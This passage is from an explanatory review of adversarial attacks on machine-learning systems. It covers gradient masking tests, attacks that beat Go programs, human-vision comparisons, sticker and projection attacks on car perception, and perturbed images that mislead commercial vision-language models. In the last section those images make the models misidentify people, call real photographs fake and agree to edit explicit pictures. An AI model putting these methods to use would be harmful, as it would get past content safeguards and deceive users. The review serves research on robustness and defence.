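Habibi and colleagues checked for masked gradients, partly by lengthening the attack. Under PGD with an L∞ limit, accuracy fell from 79.80% after 10 steps to 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100. They take the steady fall as a sign that the gradients are useful. The attack was still causing new errors when it stopped, and the longest run did slightly more damage than AutoAttack. Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left accuracy at 81.81%. The attacks that use gradients did more damage, as expected if gradients are not masked.

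The transfer test was less reassuring. Perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 cut the new network's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the headline figure. Transferred attacks should not beat direct ones, so the direct attacks were probably too weak. Under the L2 limit, transferred attacks also lowered accuracy more than PGD did, to 78.52% compared with 82.11%. Habibi and colleagues rightly conclude that the AutoAttack figure is not a worst case and that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it. Their tests already put robust accuracy at 70.59% or less, and it could be lower still if they counted only the pictures the network classified correctly under every attack.

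Randomness alone does not seem to explain the result. A variant with fixed starting directions had 85.25% clean accuracy and 76.81% robust accuracy. However, Habibi and colleagues apparently tested this variant with the randomized AutoAttack as well, which leaves out two of the standard version's four attacks. The standard version can be used on a network with no randomness, and running that test would be a useful next step.

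Proj, the step that keeps only the sideways part of each pull, is another reason for caution. When Miyato and colleagues removed it, clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9%, but robust accuracy fell from 64.9% to 0.1%. A calculation suggests how Proj could disrupt an attack. Suppose a pull of strength 10 acts at 30° to an arrow, and ignore the arrow's own rotation. The sideways part of the pull is 5, which turns the arrow by about 79°, so it overshoots the pull by 49°. The next step turns it back by 82°, leaving it 34° from the pull, on the side where it started. Without Proj, the arrow would come within 3° of the pull's direction in a single step.

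If a trained network contains pulls this strong, its arrows will keep swinging, and a gradient computed at one point will be a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. Miyato and colleagues observed noisy arrows when N was 2. This does not prove that the gradients are masked, and the overshoot can happen for any N, so it cannot by itself explain the collapse at N = 4. But an evaluator could start by attacking a copy of the trained network without Proj and transferring the result to the full network. The equivalent step, using a copy without CrossMax, was the most damaging one against the multi-resolution ensemble.

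Averaging over more runs may also help the attacker. Habibi and colleagues averaged over 20 runs in AutoAttack and five in PGD, whereas Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 against the ensemble and found that using enough runs was crucial. AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate the robustness of a randomized network. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov et al. (2025) report that one of their ensembles kept 90.8% accuracy under the full AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack with the same budget.

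Training may be less stable than it appears from the five main runs. In a table of additional experiments, two runs with the same listed settings have robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, and Habibi and colleagues do not explain the difference. No independent re-test appears to have been published, so the method is promising but not yet proof that a better bias can replace adversarial training.

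### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest programs beat any human. They learn by playing against themselves and choose each move by combining a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations. The number of positions searched, called visits, measures how much computation goes into a move.

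Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest public Go program. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but could not see the weights. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

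After Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, a second attacker used a more effective one. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not respond until it is too late. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search, and 95.7% when the program used 4,096 visits, at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of games against the unpatched program even when that program used 10 million visits. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. The attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out.

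Tseng and colleagues tested three remedies. The first, devised by KataGo's developer, started a small share of the training games from hand-made positions with such rings. The second was nine rounds of retraining, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, trained from scratch on its own games until it played at about the level of top professionals. The researchers then trained new attackers against each program.

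| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Offer of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Smaller group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
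| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The "offer of two stones" is a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot take a stone back because of a rule against repeating positions. The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions, and every retrained program reliably beat the attackers it had already faced. But training the final attacker in the nine rounds took only about a quarter of the computation used to train its opponent.

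The most direct test of inductive bias was to replace the convolutional network with a transformer, which was still vulnerable to the ring attack. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local calculation that breaks down for large groups. If that were the whole cause, the transformer would have been immune. But even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. In a separate study, a hybrid of the two architectures did better on a set of ring positions but was still vulnerable.

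Go removes several of the rival explanations that complicate the image experiments. The attacker makes only legal, visible moves, so the attack doesn't depend on a perturbation too small to see. The rules determine who has won, so the correct label is not in doubt. A program need not give up ordinary playing strength to be robust. Novices can also easily learn a rule that defends against the ring.

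The way the programs learn may still be to blame. A program that only plays itself may rarely meet such rings, so its training games may teach it little about how to judge them. This fault in the data could explain why the first attack worked, but it explains less well why retraining kept failing. By the ninth round, the programs had seen many ring captures, and 18% of the games in each round were against the latest attacker. They still learned to handle only the rings they had seen, not the general rule, although a person would find the new variants hardly any harder to defend against. This looks like a bias towards narrow fixes, which convolutional networks and transformers may share. A much larger and more varied set of attacks might still make the programs learn the general rule, but producing the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

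## Comparisons with human vision

Blaming the learner's bias assumes that a better bias is possible, and human vision is the usual example, because people barely notice the perturbations that fool networks. However, researchers cannot compute the gradient of a brain, so they have to design perturbations against networks and test whether these also fool people. The comparison therefore favours people, since a transferred attack is normally weaker than a direct one.

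### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once. They put an extra layer in front of the networks to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its range, which is four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit and large enough to see. Then 38 people sorted the pictures into two classes, such as cats and dogs. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern.

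A change that large could cause mistakes simply by degrading the picture. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which made it almost harmless to networks. People made more mistakes with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an experiment with the same design and number of people, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright version than with the control. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane altered to look like a dog to networks. They chose the attacker's class more often than expected by chance.

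The altered pictures generally did not fool people who had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that the brain has many feedback connections, which most image classifiers lack, and these may correct the error if they have enough time. The second is that people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that cannot be found using networks without feedback. Only the first explanation would be evidence that people have a better bias than the networks.

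### Small budgets and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues later used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and let people look for as long as they liked. Each of three experiments had about 390 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, the two versions of a photograph of, say, an omelette were altered towards "cat" and "truck". The researchers asked which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. A general preference for the sharper picture could not explain choices that changed with the question.

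People's choices followed the attack about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over the perturbation budgets. At 2/255 they followed it on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations followed it on 85.3%. The shift in people's choices is reliable but tiny, and it is a much weaker effect than misclassifying a picture. When participants classified a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255.

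Other studies disagree about how much human and network vision have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give, even for pictures resembling television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial features. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and answers, agreement fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' design is less open to this objection, because both pictures in a pair come from the same photograph.

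### Perturbations that change what people see

Perturbations made on adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those made on ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine classes of animal. Perturbations with an L2 budget of 30, made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, led people to choose a class other than the original in about 90% of answers. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in part of a picture from the target class. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

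An L2 budget of 30 is large, however, since the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows an L2 norm of at most about 6. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that above an L2 norm of about 20, an attacker can fool people just by pasting another object into the picture. Some of the altered pictures may therefore show a different animal, in which case the people who named it were right. But people's answers stay stable under random changes of the same size, so these experiments still show that stability under random noise is poor evidence of stability under chosen changes.

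Fooling people took a perturbation about twice as large as fooling a second, separately trained copy of the robust network. This comparison is fairer than most because both faced attacks designed for a different network. It still favors people, since a perturbation should transfer more easily to a network of the same type than to a brain.

### Recordings from the visual cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, came closer to a direct attack by recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Each day they showed the monkey ordinary and altered pictures, trained a network to predict the responses, and used that network to design better perturbations for the next day. Over the last four days, the effect of a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 grew 2.7-fold.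 People asked to detect such a perturbation were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

To compare neurons with network units, Guo and colleagues divided the change in each response by its normal variation across pictures. The monkey's neural sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher, because the researchers could attack the brain only through an approximate model. Changing a picture by a norm of about 2.5 could make a site respond as strongly to a picture from the class that normally excites it least as to one from the class that excites it most.

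The monkey might still identify the picture correctly, because later stages of its brain may correct the errors, or the errors of separate neurons may cancel out. Robust perception does not seem to require robust neurons, so copying the responses of single neurons may not give a network the bias it needs.

More recent work also finds that robust networks are better models of the brain. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes subtle changes to pictures that shift the activity of whole groups of neurons in high-level primate visual cortex towards a chosen pattern. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses human brain scans to test models of the areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Small perturbations revealed brain-like directions of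 response only in the adversarially trained models.

### How many directions a class extends in

Salvatore and colleagues compared networks with people without testing any human subjects. They sampled the pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class by altering random noise until the network's confidence passed 90%, and collected up to a million of these pictures.

They estimated the dimension of the collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ along the directions in which the pictures vary:

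(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. Directions with little variance add little to the ratio, so a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others gives a ratio of only about 4.

The second estimate uses the distances from each picture to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the collection. In d dimensions, the second distance is typically 2^(1/d) times the first, so it is twice as long on a line but only 3.5% longer in 20 dimensions. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so the high values below are lower bounds.

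| CIFAR-10 pictures of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | About 10 | About 20 |
| Ordinary network's confident set | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Most robust networks' confident sets | About 250 | At least 150 |

On ImageNet, the participation ratio was about 20 for photographs and over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, gave a similar result. Its set for a string of random letters was as large as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

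A formula for an idealised case connects dimension to distance. Salvatore and colleagues replace the confident set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at random in a D-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random picture to the set is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by an average squared amount of 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the set does not extend, nothing closes this gap, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the gap has a total length of about √(d/6), and the set reaches a distance R across it.

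For CIFAR-10, a set with 10 dimensions is at a squared distance of about 510. With 3,060 dimensions and a radius of 19, roughly what the researchers used, the formula gives about 15. They put the figure for a full-dimensional set at about 50. Both are far below 510, but the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 allows a squared L2 distance of only 3. The idealised model therefore explains why high-dimensional sets are close to everything, but not why real attacks find them even closer.

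Real networks followed the same trend. As robust accuracy increased across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks, dimension fell and the squared distance from noise to the confident set rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter. In the most robust networks, the lowest-dimensional classes produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer, while other samples looked like noise.

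A network can evidently gain a good deal of robustness before the dimension falls very far, which counts against the view that low dimension is necessary. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. Its "frog" set was almost as high-dimensional as that of an ordinary network, which has zero robust accuracy.

### Whether people's sets are really so small

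The photographs are a poor substitute for the set of pictures that people would accept, because people also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and behind a layer of noise. Strictly, both the human set and the network's set have all 3,072 dimensions, because a confident answer stays confident after a tiny change to any one value. The estimates instead measure how widely the sampled pictures spread.

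Added noise alone would not close the gap in the participation ratio. If a class's photographs vary by 0.25 per value along ten equal directions, adding noise of 0.1 to every value raises the ratio only from 10 to about 13. The bigger problem is that the two samples were produced differently. People took the photographs, while a search made the other images by altering noise until a network was confident. Noise varies equally in every direction, so if a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the altered images stay close to the original noise and keep nearly all 3,072 dimensions. The dimension and the distance from noise therefore partly measure the same thing.

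Gaziv and colleagues ran a similar search on people. They started from random noise, used a robust network to alter it within an L2 budget of 30, and found that people chose the intended class 70% of the time. If the human set were a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula would give a distance of about 158. The participants had to choose one of nine animals, and many of the pictures were unconvincing, so 70% overstates how often they saw the intended animal. Even so, the set of pictures that people would call a dog is probably much larger than the set of dog photographs.

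Low dimension is also not necessary for robustness in general. In one of Tanay and Griffin's examples, the left half of each picture is noise and the right half is plain black or white. The classifier uses only the right half's average brightness, so its confident set extends in nearly all 10,000 directions, twice as many as the pictures of either class do. Random noise is also very close to that set. Yet the classifier has no adversarial examples, because the actual black and white pictures are far from the boundary. Robustness depends on where the boundary lies around the pictures that matter, not on how large the set is elsewhere.

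Photographs may be different, and Salvatore and colleagues' measure is still useful because it does not use robust accuracy. Testing whether lower dimension causes robustness would require training networks to shrink these sets without showing the networks any attacks, then evaluating the networks with adaptive attacks.

### Making networks more like people

If human vision has the better bias, networks that resemble it more should be more robust. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) checked this for 118 ImageNet networks, using 106 tests of similarity to primate vision and of performance on difficult pictures. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7% at the smallest limit on input changes and no significant amount at larger limits. Some individual tests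 predicted robustness much better, especially those on texture and shape. The study used limits of at most 1/255, so the result may not hold at the larger limits usually used.

Hoak and colleagues also left out seven networks with a simulated primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them. They suspect that masked gradients inflated the robustness that Dapello and colleagues reported for this design in 2020.

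Robustness does not guarantee human-like categories either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes a search for pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagree, such as one that is classified as a lion by one network and a race car by the other. The researchers used an image generator to keep the pictures looking like objects, and 60 people judged 1,008 of them. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%, while the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be 50%, because one of the two was right by human standards on every picture, but the average did not require all four to score so close to 50%, and none did much better than the others.

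Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer measure because they were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more often. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training pictures, and the pictures in this comparison could lie outside that region.

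Training networks on brain data or human judgements would be a better test than comparing networks that are already trained. Li and colleagues (2019) added a training penalty based on neural recordings, and Dapello and colleagues (2022) matched a network's signals to those of monkey inferior temporal cortex. Both studies reported better adversarial robustness. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) aims for closer agreement with people, from fine distinctions to broad categories. The decisive comparison for human judgements still seems to be missing. It would train the same network on the same pictures with and without those judgements, then test both versions against an attacker who knows the training method.

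Even a clear human advantage would not show whether the learner is at fault. Veerabadran and colleagues list four likely reasons for such an advantage: people learn from richer experience than a set of still photographs, use their vision for many tasks, represent scenes in three dimensions, and have feedback connections. The first is a difference in data and the second a difference in tasks. Only the last two are clearly properties of the learner, and the human experiments cannot separate their effects from those of the first two.

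## Physical trials and tests of deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker could set every pixel value in a digital image. An attacker in the street controls only an object, which the camera may see from any distance and angle and in any light. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a change of a few brightness steps. Commercial systems are harder still to attack, because outsiders cannot read their parameters.

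### A printed turtle and a stop sign

The two best-known physical attacks both search for one pattern that works from many viewpoints. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, maximise

average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ·d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the object's original surface and x′ is the altered one. Each t is a random combination of viewpoint, lighting and camera noise, d measures the difference in colour, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises that difference. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while another gives it 60% from both. The average log probabilities are about −2.3 and −0.5, so the second pattern scores higher.

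Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern and photographed it 100 times. An ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one 59 times. The classifier recognised both objects reliably with their normal surfaces. Making the attack work from a wider range of viewpoints generally required a larger change to the surface, which is easier for people to see.

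Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They designed the stickers using photographs of signs taken under varied conditions, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. A network trained on 17 kinds of US road sign classified the altered sign as "speed limit 45" from all 15 test positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60°. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the network made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It classified the unaltered sign correctly every time.

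The conditions favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier, had full access to it, and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With looser cropping, the rate at which the network gave the intended wrong answer fell to about 70%. Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. At one position, the network gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

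A car also has to find a sign in the scene before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection to an early version of the sticker attack. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their attack fooled a detector too. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that attacks that work on digital pictures often fail on physical objects.

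### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs. A broader test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), gave much weaker results. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to keep them from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs.

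The researchers recreated three published sticker attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues', and designed a version of each on each of two public networks. Of the four cars tested, one recognised both types of sign and the other three recognised one type each, which made five targets and 30 combinations of attack, network and target. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather.

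In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign on every run. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign function, the attack succeeded on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. The original results were also a poor guide to which attack would work. Eykholt and colleagues' method, which had transferred least well in the laboratory (18.9%), produced one of the two successes, while the method with the best laboratory figure (89.8%) failed on every car.

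Wang and colleagues propose that the cars' memory explains much of the shortfall. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reported the sign.

Eykholt and colleagues had expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 85% of frames, the car checks ten frames, and the results are independent. The attack would win a majority vote about 99% of the time. But if the car remembers a sign after a single detection, the attack has to succeed in all ten frames, which would happen only 20% of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because an attack that works in only 15% of frames would succeed at least once in ten frames 80% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates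 of some hiding attacks dropped from roughly 50% to 90% by the older measures to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car that the attacks fooled does remember stop signs, and the one car without such a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. Another probable reason the stickers failed is that the cars' networks differ from the public ones. Three runs per combination are too few to rule out attacks that work occasionally, since an attack with a 30% success rate would fail all three runs about a third of the time.

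### Stripes, mirrors and depth

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys many ways to mislead a car besides stickers. A mirror that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier read it as 80 km/h. Some reflective patches look harmless by day and take effect only in a car's headlights. Patterns that resemble dirt on the road have misled lane-keeping software, and 3D-printed shapes have registered as vehicles on LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. Combining a camera with LiDAR does not guarantee safety, because an attacker can forge laser readings that match the camera image.

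The survey shows that the problem extends well beyond photographs, but the experiments it covers used different systems and conditions, so their success rates aren't comparable. Gupta and Passerone propose common datasets and measures for future tests. They also cite two crashes that involved no attacker, one of a Tesla in Florida and one of an Uber test car in Arizona, as evidence that vision systems lack robustness.

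Researchers at the University of Florida found a weakness in stereo cameras, which estimate depth from two views of the same scene. The software finds each point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them:

depth = (focal length × distance between the cameras) / shift

*DepthVanish* (2025) explains that repeated patterns make the matching ambiguous. Suppose a fence is 10 metres away, its stripes shift by 20 pixels, and the pattern repeats every 5 pixels. Shifts of 15 and 25 pixels then match almost as well, because each stripe lines up with a neighbouring one, but they correspond to depths of about 13 and 8 metres.

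In *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the University of Florida reports that researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of the target vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. Fences and other regular patterns can cause the same error without an attacker. The university gives no success rates, and other work suggests that the pattern must be designed with some care. In *DepthVanish*, a small patch with a plain repeated pattern had almost no effect, giving an estimate of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7, and only a more structured pattern worked.

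The same weakness appeared in trained networks and in traditional algorithms. The traditional algorithms follow fixed rules and learn nothing from data, so a learner's bias cannot explain why they failed. The more likely cause is the matching task, in which several depths fit the two pictures almost equally well. The university's team responded by changing how the algorithms and networks handle repeated patterns, instead of training the networks on more examples of them.

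Other depth errors come from the scene or the lens. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a surface texture that blends an object into its background, so that a driving system misses the obstacle. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera created a false surface much closer than the real one, even though the other lens was clean.

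### Six vision-language models

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about pictures, and people now use them to check news photographs, compare products and moderate content. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested six of these models: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. For some tasks, they used related models that generate images.

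These systems contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for the rest of the model to use. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the commercial encoders, so they ran PGD on several public versions of the caption-matching network CLIP until those encoders gave the altered picture nearly the same numbers as a different picture or phrase. They then submitted the altered picture to the commercial models. The usual limit on the change was 8/255, as on CIFAR-10.

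| What counted as success | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a photograph of a real historical event fake | 6 | 37.5% to 100% |
| Naming the wrong public figure that the attacker chose | 4 | 22.2% to 54.4% |
| Failing to name the right public figure | 4 | 84.4% to 95.6% |
| Agreeing to edit a sexually explicit picture | 3 | 70% to 100% |
| Agreeing to edit a picture of a person whom a content rule protects | 2 | 81% and 86% |

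Zhang and colleagues also give one example each of two more kinds of harm, unsafe medical advice and biased product recommendations. They consider their rates a lower bound, because they used a method about ten years old and a real attacker could test many pictures privately before posting one. But they also chose suitable pictures by hand, so the rates are not averages over everything an attacker might want.

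The first row is the hardest to interpret because a model that labels an altered photograph fake may have detected the alteration. When Zhang and colleagues showed models an altered picture beside the original, the models could identify the manipulated one. Testing the same historical photographs with equally strong random noise would show whether the models were fooled or had detected the alteration. The identity results don't have this problem, since detecting noise would not lead a model to name one particular wrong person.

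With a budget of 4/255, the attack almost never produced the chosen wrong identity. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed 32/255, because the models could otherwise read the words. Even at 8/255, an attentive person can sometimes see the change.

### Why the fault is in perception

Attackers can also make a model misbehave by hiding instructions in its input or by persuading it to break its rules. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the model follows its rules but receives the wrong description of the picture, like a careful doctor who is given another patient's X-ray. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because the request looks harmless to the model.

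The altered pictures also fooled systems that don't follow a user's instructions. Two commercial detectors of explicit images classified them as neutral, and Google's reverse image search returned results for the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues add that pictures designed to cause misrecognition transfer well between models, while pictures designed to override a model's rules transfer unreliably. These results suggest that the shared weakness is in how the systems encode pictures.

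It is less clear what the encoders share. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to low-level perception common to different architectures, but in an appendix they suggest that the perturbations work at the level of meaning. When they started from random noise and matched it to a phrase about a celebrity smoking, the result contained a recognisable figure and fragments of the words. Both explanations place the fault in the encoder, but the second implies that people can partly recognise patterns in these perturbations.

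### Whether attackers need invisible changes

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system that someone would want to attack and where the altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original. They found no compelling example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate this. Spammers create new images from scratch, and malware writers can rewrite as much of a program as they like, as long as it still works.

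Security practitioners have raised similar doubts. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and academia, looked for a real attacker who computes gradients and could not identify one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites their argument that simple, blind changes are the most practical attack on systems that detect network break-ins, because such changes require no knowledge of the model.

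Collections of reported incidents also need careful reading. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world cases, mainly from a public list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Some were demonstrations by academics who meant no harm, and others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

There seems to be no reliable count of malicious attacks. The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that they are rare, because a victim may never notice a successful attack, and an investigator who finds a misclassified picture may not check it for a perturbation. Conspicuous attacks are easier to document. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes clothing and car-wrap patterns by the security researcher Bill Swearingen that can hinder some surveillance software.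 People who wear them to avoid tracking have little reason to hide the pattern from passers-by.

Zhang and colleagues argue that vision-language models have changed the situation. If a user sees an ordinary news photograph and a trusted model labels it fake, the attack works because nothing in the picture looks wrong. This is a better example than any available in 2018, but it only partly answers Gilmer and colleagues' objection. Zhang and colleagues say that an attack can succeed even if some users notice the change, so invisibility helps the attacker but isn't essential. Invisibility hardly matters for getting forbidden pictures past a filter, because the people who want them will accept visible noise. The study demonstrates what attackers could do, but doesn't report that anyone has done it.

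### Errors shared across makers

The vision-language results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples occur only in small research networks trained on too few pictures. Six companies built these models at a far larger scale than any CIFAR-10 network, and a decade-old attack still worked on all of them in at least some tasks. Ordinary training at commercial scale has not removed the cause of the errors, whatever it is.

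The same results don't show which part of the learner is responsible. The companies may use similar architectures, similar training methods and many of the same pictures from the web, and any of these could produce shared errors. The stereo camera results are a reason not to blame the learner too quickly. Failed attacks in the car tests are also hard to interpret. When a sticker doesn't fool a car, the network may have learned a more robust rule or just a different one, or the car's other software may have relied on an earlier detection of the sign. To separate these causes, a manufacturer would have to train two versions of its network that differ in one respect, such as the architecture, and attack each of them directly.
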